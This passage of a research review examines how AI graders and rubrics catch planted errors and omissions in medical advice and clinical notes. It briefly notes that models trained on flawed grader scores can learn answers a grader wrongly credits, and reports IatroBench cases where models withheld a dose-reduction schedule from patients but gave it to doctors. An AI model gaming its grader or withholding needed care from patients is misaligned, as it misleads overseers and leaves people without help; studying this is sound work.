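With the generic rubric, the paired AUROC depended heavily on the grader. GPT-4.1 scored 0.211 higher than Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and on hard pairs Qwen scored the false answer higher more often than the correct one. RubricHub's detailed criteria reduced the gap to 0.041. On hard pairs, Qwen with the detailed rubric did better than GPT-4.1 with the generic one. If a criterion states a fact, a model can check whether an answer contains it, even when the model could not have supplied the fact itself.

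More detail did not always help, though. OpenRubrics narrowed the gap between graders mainly because GPT-4.1 did worse with it than with the generic rubric. A likely reason is that the OpenRubrics criteria neither name the facts nor tell the grader to check accuracy across the whole answer. A list of facts also adds little for a grader that already knows them. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the generic rubric than with RubricHub on easy pairs (0.933 against 0.907) and medium pairs (0.863 against 0.798), although the confidence intervals overlap.

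To find out which criteria made the difference, the researchers classified all 5,633 that RubricHub had written for the 195 hard questions. They found that 79% were factual, meaning they could be checked against a reference book, while the rest concerned things like tone, structure and completeness. Without the factual criteria, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC on hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Removing four-fifths of any rubric would produce some extra ties, but among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, the factual ones were also twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the false one.

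The researchers gave RubricHub the body of the abstract whose conclusion was the correct answer, which someone writing a real benchmark would not have. Even with this text and GPT-4.1 as the grader, the false answer outscored the correct one in 19% of hard pairs. A much simpler model, which only tests whether one text supports another, did almost as well as RubricHub on the hard pairs when given the same abstract.

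Rubric writers therefore have to trade off how specific a criterion is against how many errors it covers. In the levothyroxine example, a criterion that states the usual starting dose would let almost any grader catch the overdose, but it would not help them catch bad advice on taking calcium tablets at the same time. A generic penalty for inaccurate information covers both mistakes, but only if the grader knows enough to recognize them.

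### Changing the grader

If generic criteria depend on the grader's knowledge, a better grader should catch more errors with the same rubric. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 2,039 HealthBench pairs, in which o3 wrote the answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted the errors. They graded the pairs with GPT-4.1, the standard grader, and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GLM 5.2.

| Grader | Sound version scored higher | Tie | Flawed version scored higher | Paired AUROC |
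|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |
| Majority vote of the three | 33.8% | 59.9% | 6.2% | 0.638 |

Ties remained the most common result for every grader, though only narrowly for GLM. Fewer ties did not always mean better detection. Compared with GPT-4.1, GLM scored the sound version higher in about ten more pairs per hundred, but it also scored the flawed version higher in about eight more. Gemini's improvement was more useful because it did not favor the flawed version more often.

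The results by error type help to separate the rubric's faults from the grader's. When Gemini replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader, paired AUROC rose from 0.512 to 0.780 for additional diagnoses, from 0.686 to 0.851 for under-triage and from 0.591 to 0.722 for wrong diagnoses. The rubrics had not changed, so GPT-4.1 had been missing errors that could be caught with the existing criteria. For threshold errors, paired AUROC went from 0.549 to 0.539. A better grader can't do much there because so few of these errors have a relevant question-specific criterion. Dosage errors were in between, rising from 0.555 to 0.630.

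The three graders also disagreed more on generic criteria than on question-specific ones. Depending on the pair, two graders gave the same mark on 88% to 91% of question-specific criteria but on only 71% to 82% of generic ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 to 0.82 for question-specific criteria and 0.31 to 0.61 for generic ones.

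Graders can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy with 3,486 decisions about whether an answer meets a criterion. The criteria come from tests of how well models follow instructions, not from medicine, and people wrote or checked all of them. The researchers kept only cases on which four AI graders had disagreed when marking a whole list of criteria at once. If the four agreed when they judged the criterion on its own, the case went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models reviewed their arguments, and the case went into a hard set if those two agreed.

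On the hard set, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63%, where 50% is chance. GPT-4o scored 56%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%. o3's score is inflated because it was one of the two models that supplied the reference verdicts. Those verdicts are also imperfect, since human annotators agreed with only 85% of a sample of 160 from both sets. The researchers deliberately chose disputed cases, so these figures don't measure the error rate of ordinary grading. But they show that GPT-4.1, the April 2025 model that HealthBench uses as its standard grader, is much less accurate than some other models on difficult decisions.

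How a grader works through a rubric also affects how well it grades. On a mixed sample of easy and hard cases, GPT-4.1 reached 82% when it considered one criterion at a time and explained its reasoning first, but 63% when it marked the whole list at once without reasoning. HealthBench already uses a separate call for each criterion, so it has part of this benefit. Pan and colleagues found that graders had particular trouble with requirements about overall quality, scope and task completion, which have no clear-cut test. HealthBench's generic criteria have much the same weakness. Grading mistakes become more serious when developers use the scores for training, because a model can then learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly credits.

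### Faults in the criteria themselves

A badly written criterion can lead even a perfect grader to give an unhelpful mark. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ways a rubric can fail, based on three experts' assessments of 85 rubrics for tasks such as coding, creative writing and research. A rubric can lack a criterion for something the task requires. A criterion can be "ungrounded", meaning that the grader must verify a fact without being given the right answer. It can also bundle several requirements together, use subjective terms, or test the wrong thing or be too rigid. Finally, a rubric can be easy to game, count the same requirement twice, or give good and bad answers similar scores.

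Rubrics written by experts can still have gaps. In a study of non-medical rubrics, Qi and colleagues found missing criteria in 47% of those written by humans and 37% of those written by AI models. The human-written rubrics were less often subjective (53% compared with 87%), but they were more often misaligned or too rigid (63% compared with 20%).

Dixit and Hosseini had five AI models check HealthBench Professional for the same list of faults. By majority vote, 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt implied, and 20.6% of criteria were ungrounded. But the models often disagreed. One flagged 1.6% of the rubrics as easy to game, and another flagged 41.9%. The majority flagged 11.3% of criteria as bundled, whereas GPT-5.4 alone had flagged 29.6%. The models were much more consistent when using the criteria to grade answers (kappa of 0.74 to 0.88) than when looking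 for faults in the rubrics (average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of fault). Clinicians have not yet checked these fault labels.

Dixit and Hosseini tested how only one fault, bundling, affected scores. They split each bundled criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them, and had the same grader mark the same answers again. For example, if a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs, an answer that mentions one gets 6 points before the split and 2 afterwards. Splitting criteria of this type lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations that contained them. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by about 19 percentage points, because answers could now earn partial credit. The ranking of the six models tested stayed the same.

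Splitting should also make some planted errors easier to detect. If an answer gives all three warning signs correctly and a tester then makes one wrong, the bundled criterion still awards 6 points, while the three separate criteria award 4 in total. Dixit and Hosseini did not test this. They point out that "at least one" may be what the physician meant. If so, the split rubric would penalise answers for leaving out things the patient did not need.

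Making rubrics longer is not enough either. Farrow and colleagues grouped HealthBench questions by the number of criteria in their rubrics. Paired AUROC was 0.573 in the group with the shortest rubrics, 0.638 in the group with about 10 to 13 criteria, and 0.597 in the group with the longest, though these differences are within the margin of error. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but among pairs with different scores, the sound version scored higher 88% of the time in the group with the shortest rubrics and only 68% in the group with the longest. Each irrelevant criterion gives the grader another chance to mark two identical passages differently.

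### Criteria for known types of error

Physicians can name the common types of mistakes even if they can't foresee every one. Farrow and colleagues turned the definitions of their 13 error types into negative criteria worth −7 points each. GPT-4.1 then applied all 13 to the original HealthBench answers and to the 1,921 flawed versions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 flagged an answer under the criterion for the error the researchers had planted.

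| Planted error | Flawed answers flagged | Original answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Over-triage | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Treatment error | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| Additional diagnosis | 59.5% | 0.0% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.8% | 0.0% |
| Under-triage | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Dosage error | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Threshold error | 16.7% | 1.8% |

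The result for fabricated evidence is mostly an illusion, though it looks like the greatest success because the ordinary HealthBench rubrics hardly registered this error. The researchers took 30 answers with invented studies and replaced them with real ones published after 2024. GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of the 30 as fabricated, in one case on the grounds that 2026 was still in the future. When they repeated the test with ten older studies, which could have been in the model's training data, it flagged eight. The criterion evidently detects that an answer cites a particular study, not that the study is invented. The original answers were probably not flagged because few of them cited studies in this way. On a benchmark, this criterion would lower the scores of well-sourced answers.

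The results for treatment errors are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 flagged 61.8% of them and none of the corresponding original answers, without needing a criterion written for the particular treatment. It often confused one type of error with another, which makes little difference to a score but would matter to someone using the flags to correct an answer. The criterion about failing to seek information was unusable because about 45% of the original answers triggered it.

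For doses and thresholds, this repair is limited by what the grader knows. GPT-4.1 was explicitly told to look for wrong doses and still missed more than two-thirds of them. It missed five-sixths of the wrong thresholds. At least with this grader, a generic penalty for inaccurate information would therefore be a poor substitute for a criterion that states the correct number. Newer models may know more doses, but the test was easier than real use because the criteria described exactly the types of error the researchers had planted.

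### Looking up the claims

The other repair is to give the grader evidence instead of more criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that adding retrieved guidelines or drug references is already a common way to extend AI grading in medicine. Farrow and colleagues built a simple version with Google searches. In their version, GPT-4.1 splits an answer into claims, about 32 on average, writes a search query for each, and judges whether the results support the claim.

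They tried it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the sound and flawed versions had received the same rubric score. GPT-4.1 extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs. The check flagged 87.5% of these extracted errors as unsupported, including 94% of wrong doses, 73% of wrong thresholds and every piece of fabricated evidence. Overall, it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. The grading model was unchanged, so the improvement came from the search results.

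The difficulty is that the check also flagged 55.3% of the originals, a figure Farrow and colleagues describe in two ways. In the main text, they present it as the share of original answers with claims that the check flagged. In an appendix note, they describe it as the result of the same check on the original version of the claim that was later changed.

These descriptions have very different implications. If 55.3% is the share of answers with at least one flag among some 32 claims, the check flags only about 2.5% of individual claims, assuming that flags occur independently. A clinician could easily review that many. If it is the share of original claims that the check flagged before someone introduced errors into them, the check distinguishes poorly between true and false claims. If one claim in twenty were false, and the check flagged 87.5% of false claims and 55.3% of true ones, only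 about one flag in thirteen would mark a false claim.

Some of the flags on original answers may be correct, because o3's unverified answers may already have contained mistakes. "Unsupported" means only that the search results did not back the claim, which can happen because the claim is false, the query was poor, or the advice is too specific to one patient for any web page to confirm. Clinicians would have to examine the flagged claims to tell which explanation applies.

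A more reliable set of sources might reduce false alarms. The researchers considered MedScore, a more thorough method that checks claims against a collection of medical texts, but it produced about 170 claims per answer. Checking them all with GPT-4.1 would have exceeded the remaining budget, and the full collection needed about 300 GB of memory.

Neither repair helps much with omissions. When the researchers removed something important from answers, the targeted criterion flagged 2.2% of them. The researchers left omissions out of the search test because when a warning is missing, there is no claim for the checker to look up.

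## Why are omissions harder to catch than false statements?

A grader can check a false statement directly. If an answer recommends 10 milligrams of levothyroxine, the grader can compare that dose with a criterion, a search result or its own knowledge. But if an answer never mentions that chest pain is a reason to seek help, every sentence in it may still be true. The grader will notice the omission only if something other than the answer reminds it of the missing warning.

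DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* that when an answer describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, patients see no sign that anything is missing, so they have no reason to look elsewhere.

### Finding deleted text

Language models have trouble identifying missing text even when they are given the complete version. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. It then gave 14 models the original and shortened texts and asked which lines were missing, a task that a simple file-comparison program does perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of the lines it lists that are missing. GPT-4.1, the standard grader for HealthBench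 and LiveMedBench, scored 49.3%.

The researchers then reversed the task for three of the models by inserting lines from Harry Potter. The models found almost all of the inserted lines in the poems, with F1 scores near 99.5%, and scored at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find deletions instead. They also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem in medicine, where a single missing warning can matter most.

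Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss omissions because of how attention works, the mechanism that relates one part of a text to another. The model compares the word it is processing with a stored "key" for each of the other words it can see. A deleted line has no key, so there is nothing for the model to match. When the researchers put a marker at each deletion, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation, but a marker would help any reader by showing where to look.

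These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well find deleted lines more reliably. But the test supplied the complete original and could also have marked the gaps. Medical grading has no complete original to compare with the answer, and nobody can mark a gap without already knowing what belongs there.

### Asking whether an answer is complete

DeLucia and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, tested whether AI graders can recognise incomplete medical advice. They call an answer incomplete if what it leaves out could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care. The graders were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, the medical model whose weak answers made planted errors easier to detect.

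Each grader used three styles of rubric. The first was a three-point scale for how much important content was missing, and the second was a five-point scale for how much harm the gaps could do. Neither scale states what the answer should contain, so the grader's judgment is open-ended. The third was a checklist of criteria specific to the question, scored by the share met. The researchers also tried versions of the two scales with worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information.

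The answers came from two collections, MedExpert and HealthBench. MedExpert has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how harmful that was, and they judged 34% of the answers incomplete. HealthBench supplied 1,281 single-question conversations, each with an "ideal" answer.

| Rubric given to the grader | AUC on HealthBench | AUC on MedExpert |
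|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.50–0.64 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Three-point scale with examples | 0.54–0.63 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Five-point scale | 0.53–0.66 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Five-point scale with examples | 0.59–0.64 | 0.49–0.55 |
| Checklist | 0.85–0.93 (circular) | 0.50–0.51 |

Excluding the circular result, the ordinary AUC (not paired AUROC) ranges from 0.49 to 0.66 across the three graders. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, depending on the grader, which is about as many as if they chose answers at random.

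The examples mostly made graders flag more answers. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, adding examples raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama found from 4% to 47%. Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so the examples did not reliably help graders tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

The HealthBench figures need care because no clinician judged those answers directly. GPT-4.1 marked each "ideal" answer against the physicians' positive criteria, and the researchers counted an answer as complete if it met at least three-quarters of them. By that standard, 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete. The checklist graders applied the same criteria to the same answers, so their high AUC shows mainly that they agreed with GPT-4.1, and DeLucia and colleagues exclude that AUC for this reason. For MedExpert, clinicians noted what was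 missing themselves, and every rubric did about as well as guessing.

Even when the grader and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, the grader identified the clinician's concern in only 24.6% of cases. Their concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case about weightlifting in pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The grader objected that the answer did not say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who used the grader's verdict to correct the answer would add the grader's points but still leave out the warning about falling weights.

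The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders, sorted these reasons into categories after the researchers had labelled some examples for it. The graders were also fairly small models, and a stronger model might notice more omissions.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Clinical notes allow a cleaner test because there is a record of what they should contain. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes to test which mistakes these checks detect. The flawed note in each pair either omits one fact from the consultation (298 pairs) or contains something added or altered (202 pairs).

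Removing a fact from a note was difficult, partly because about a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of their attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. They also could not use doctors' own notes as the standard, because all 98 that they audited differed from the transcript in some material way. They therefore repaired the notes before planting errors in them.

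Researchers tested eight versions of an ordinary AI check, all with the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked only about accuracy or also about completeness, whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure, equivalent to paired AUROC, ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

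Those figures depend on having the complete note for comparison, which a hospital would not have. When the model was given a single note, asking about completeness made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. With a yes-or-no verdict, the share it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3% for notes with omissions and from 8.9% to 31.8% for complete notes.

A Gemini model did better, with a paired AUROC of 0.68 for omissions, but it still scored much higher on false content, at 0.96. Giving the GPT model more room to reason improved its detection of both omissions and false content, but widened the gap between them. People may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

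### Turning a missing fact into a question about a present one

Fox and colleagues propose checking the note for specific facts instead of asking whether anything is missing. One model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 on average. Another step removes poorly supported items and grades the rest by severity. A model then checks whether each remaining fact is in the note, answering questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

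They also found a version that works within one prompt. They had used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the rewrites that score better. Its best prompt had the model list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. This worked poorly until the researchers gave the model enough room to do it. For the figures below, they ran the prompt three times on each note and took the majority verdict.

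| Method | Paired AUROC, added or altered content | Paired AUROC, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, one verdict | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, one verdict | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, average of eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
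| Listing and checking in one prompt | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The system with separate checks caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. The single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. Both did better on omissions graded critical, with the separate checks catching 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. The single prompt returns only a low score, while the separate checks identify the missing fact, so a doctor can correct the note without rereading the whole transcript.

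In a smaller set of notes, an ordinary grader reached a paired AUROC of 0.570 for omissions. With the list of facts but still only one overall score, it reached 0.634. A grader that returned a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list alone therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, which supports HealthBench's practice of grading each criterion separately.

Checking for listed facts is less effective against added or altered content, where it scored 0.661. A note with an invented examination finding can still contain every genuine fact, so it passes all the checks. Similarly, a list of positive criteria can miss fabricated studies in medical advice. Both repairs also miss most cases where a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

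Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and Fox's team designed the system with separate checks. The system also resembles the method the team used to build the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. When the system disagreed with an ordinary AI check on ten notes, Fox, who is a physician, judged them without knowing which result came from which and sided with the system every time. Outside clinicians have not repeated that exercise. In the team's favour, a much simpler fact-listing method with different prompts performed about as well on the same pairs, and the team has released the notes and prompts.

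The published rates also do not carry over to real use. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, and with a stricter cut-off these rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the review missed, because real notes leave out more than one fact.

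### Why rubrics catch omissions better than wrong doses

Tests with errors planted in HealthBench answers seem to contradict the view that omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Farrow and colleagues found that the rubrics detected omissions more often than dosage errors (paired AUROC of 0.615 versus 0.541).

This is because a physician had already listed what the answer should include. With a criterion such as "tells her to have a blood test after six to eight weeks", the grader can check whether specific advice is present instead of having to notice that it is missing, as with the fact-listing repair. HealthBench suits this approach because most of its physician-written criteria describe things a good answer should contain. Its rubrics had a relevant criterion much more often for the planted omissions than for the wrong doses. When GPT-4.1 had only a generic criterion about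 missing steps, it flagged almost none of the same omissions.

Omissions are therefore harder to catch than false statements when the grader has no list of what an answer should include, but they can be easier to catch when it has a good one. The list helps only with items someone thought to include, and in the thyroid example nobody included the warning about chest pain.

The figure of 0.615 may also be too favourable. The editing model planted omissions by deleting something from an answer that o3 had written, and a step that o3 included is more likely to be one that a physician also listed in the rubric. If both o3 and the physician left out a warning, the editing model cannot delete it and the rubric does not check for it. Those gaps could be the most important ones, because repeated testing with the same rubric would not reveal them.

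### Advice comes without a transcript

Listing facts works for notes because the consultation determines what goes on the list. If the patient mentioned an allergy, it is in the transcript, and a fact that nobody mentioned does not belong in the note. A question about levothyroxine may be only two sentences long, so the list of things a safe answer must include has to come from medical knowledge. Any answer of reasonable length will leave out most of what is true about the drug, and someone has to decide which omissions are dangerous.

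DeLucia and colleagues came closest to testing this repair on advice when they tried checklists on MedExpert. The graders had no physician-written criteria for those questions, so a model wrote the checklists, using two similar HealthBench questions and their criteria as examples. The resulting AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, about chance level. With its checklist, GPT-5 Mini flagged essentially every incomplete answer, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete. That is the same share as in the whole collection, so flagging every answer would have worked as well.

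Most false alarms came from checklists that required too much. In about 81% of the cases where a checklist led a grader to reject an answer that clinicians considered complete, the clinicians regarded the missing items as optional. A milder form of the problem occurs with consultation notes. Fox and colleagues used a simple method that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that was missing one or more. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

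Grading the items by importance solved much of that problem for notes, but models need guidance to do it. Two leading models that graded the same details without written instructions agreed little (kappa of 0.18), while a different pair given a written severity rubric reached 0.66. DeLucia and colleagues gave every checklist item equal weight and used fairly small models. A stronger system that flagged only critical gaps might therefore do better than their results suggest, but it would still need a reliable source for the checklist.

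### How the definition of an omission changes the count

A physician can write the list by hand if there are few questions. Gringras (2026) did this for the 60 scenarios in *IatroBench*, with six to eight critical actions for each. He chose situations where the help a patient needs is likely to conflict with a model's safety training, so the results do not describe ordinary health questions. Omissions are also common outside such cases. They made up about three-quarters of the errors in NOHARM, a study of 31 models.

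In one scenario, a patient has taken 2 mg of alprazolam three times a day for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, the family doctor will not prescribe the drug, and ten days of tablets remain. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one in all five responses that Gringras analysed, though it warned about the danger of stopping and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. When the scenario instead had a psychiatrist ask about the same case, Opus gave a schedule all five times.

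Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers from all six models, including its own. It rated harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4 and harm from false or dangerous statements on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Mean omission harm (0–4) | Mean commission harm (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 |
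| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

Every model scored higher for omission harm than for commission harm, but the two scales are different. Mistral Large averaged about a fifth of the maximum on both, so its higher omission score does not show that it did more harm by leaving things out. Comparing models is more informative. DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini have almost the same omission score, but Mistral's commission score is more than twice Gemini's. GPT-5.2 has the lowest commission score and the second-highest omission score, although 18 of its 125 graded responses were empty. These received the maximum omission score, but a test of false statements alone would have counted them as harmless. Without them, GPT-5.2's omission score would be 0.64, the lowest of any model.

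Models sometimes omit information they know. On 22 scenarios with one version from a patient and one from a doctor, the five models other than GPT-5.2 had omission scores 0.38 points higher, on average, for the patient. In the subset where Opus marked each critical action, these models performed 68.9% of the actions that conflict with safety training when answering patients and 82.0% when answering doctors, counting partial performance as half. For other critical actions, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%. The two versions also differ in wording and some clinical details, so who is asking may not explain the whole gap.

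A second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, counted far fewer omissions. Both models graded 767 responses. Opus found some omission harm in 551 of them, and Gemini gave 477 of those (86.6%) a score of zero. The average score was 1.06 from Opus and 0.15 from Gemini, and their agreement was close to chance (kappa = 0.014).

Much of the disagreement between Opus and Gemini comes from their instructions. Opus marked each critical action on the physician's list before it scored the response. Under its rubric, Gemini first checked whether the response gave the user at least one concrete way forward. If it did, the omission score could not exceed 1, whatever else was missing. A refusal that sends the patient to an emergency department meets that condition. Gemini gave all ten of Opus's answers about alprazolam an omission score of zero, whether or not they contained a schedule.

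Even when both models used the same rubric, on a separate sample of 351 responses, Opus's omission scores were 0.50 points higher on average. Gringras found that Anthropic's models gave the highest scores for omission harm and Google's the lowest, with OpenAI's in between.

The physicians' scores do not support the conclusion that Gemini missed the harm and Opus found it. Gringras and a second physician graded 100 responses with Gemini's rubric, and each physician's scores matched Gemini's at least about as closely as they matched the other physician's. The right answer in the alprazolam case is also open to dispute. The benchmark's reference answer describes ten days as too short for a safe full reduction, and no guideline endorses its schedule, so a doctor could reasonably prefer to send the patient to someone who can prescribe. No physician independently checked Opus's grades for the critical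 actions, so it is unclear how many of the 477 omissions were real.

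## Can an answer score well and still contain one dangerous error?

An answer can score well and still contain a dangerous error, even when a criterion names the error and the grader notices it. The score is a sum, so points for good advice can offset points lost for dangerous advice.

Suppose the positive criteria for a question add up to 60 points, and a sound answer earns 51 of them, for a score of 0.85. A second answer earns the same 51 points but also recommends a drug that could kill the patient. If no criterion covers this mistake, the second answer also scores 0.85. If a criterion worth −10 covers it, the score falls to 41/60, or 0.68. A third answer with nothing dangerous in it would also score 0.68 if it matched the first but left out five minor items worth 2 points each, such as a tip about keeping a symptom diary.

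The largest penalty HealthBench allows is −10 points, and its effect depends on the total points for the positive criteria. It lowers the score by 0.40 if they add up to 25 points, by 0.17 if they add up to 60, and by 0.10 if they add up to 100. The same dangerous error therefore lowers the score least on the questions with the most thorough rubrics. On the 60-point rubric, an answer that meets every positive criterion but recommends the lethal drug still scores 50/60 = 0.83, almost as much as the safe answer.

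Averaging over many questions reduces the penalty further. If one answer in a hundred contained such an error and lost 0.17 for it, the benchmark's average would fall by 0.0017, or 0.17 points on a 100-point scale.

### A rubric made of possible actions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric built around the harm that advice could do. Its benchmark, NOHARM, uses written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist about a patient. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten further changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, adding 1,000 variants.

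Each criterion is an action a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. To find the actions, the researchers prompted eight AI models for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Physicians writing a HealthBench rubric have to imagine what a future answer might get wrong, whereas NOHARM's list starts from bad advice that models produced. The list can still miss a mistake that none of the eight models suggested.

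Three physicians independently rated every action on a scale from 1 to 9, which gave 12,747 ratings. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mean mild harm, and 4 to 6 mean the action's value is uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. For example, if two rated an action 9 and the third rated it 8, leaving it out counts as a moderate error.

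This cautious rule is needed. The raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but agreement here means that the three ratings fell within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm.

The main score weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. It combines precision, the weighted share of an answer's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that the answer includes. In an invented case with two appropriate actions of severe weight, three of moderate weight and eight of mild weight, the weights total 48 + 24 + 8 = 80. An answer that omits one severe-weight action has a recall of 56/80 = 0.70, while one that omits all eight mild-weight actions has a recall of 72/80 = 0.90.

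The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, not because they judged one severe harm to be medically equal to 24 mild ones. The result is still an average, so good advice can offset bad. The share of cases with potential for severe harm, which Wu and colleagues report separately, is more useful because adding good advice to an answer that contains a severe error does not lower it.

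In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure and blue skin. Her next dose was due in two weeks and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead, with medicines to prevent another reaction, a slower infusion, checks every 15 minutes and a warning about the risk. Its plan was careful except for the decision to give the drug, and a rubric with points for monitoring and counselling would reward most of it.

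NOHARM handles wrong doses less well. An answer that recommends the right drug at the wrong dose gets half credit for that action. This is better than HealthBench, where such errors usually leave the score unchanged. But the deduction is the same for a slightly low dose as for a hundredfold overdose, unless the overdose is listed separately as an inappropriate action.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

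The main results cover 20 AI models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Doing nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, and every model did better than that. In the other 63%, the physicians had not unanimously marked any action as essential, so no omission could count as severe. The worst model's advice carried potential for severe harm in 24.6% of all cases. If at least four-fifths of that came from omissions, the model left out something essential in roughly half of the cases that had an essential action to omit.

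Google's Gemini models graded the answers. One extracted the actions from each answer and matched them to the list, and another corrected the matches. On 1,410 decisions that three physicians had also made, the grader's agreement with the physicians averaged a kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. Using a Claude model to correct the matches gave almost the same result, at 0.816.

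Even with high agreement, what should count as an omission remains open to question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is very strict and often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might arrange without a reminder. The rates therefore describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. The general models scored higher when the prompt asked for complete recommendations, so at least some of the gaps came from how much a default answer covers, not from missing medical knowledge. The rankings are more robust than the rates, because they changed little when the researchers left out whole categories of action, including counselling.

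### Doctors with access to the same advice

A doctor who reads the AI's answer could in principle fill its gaps. Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians in the United States each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked, including AI, for the other two. The same grader scored their plans with the same rubric.

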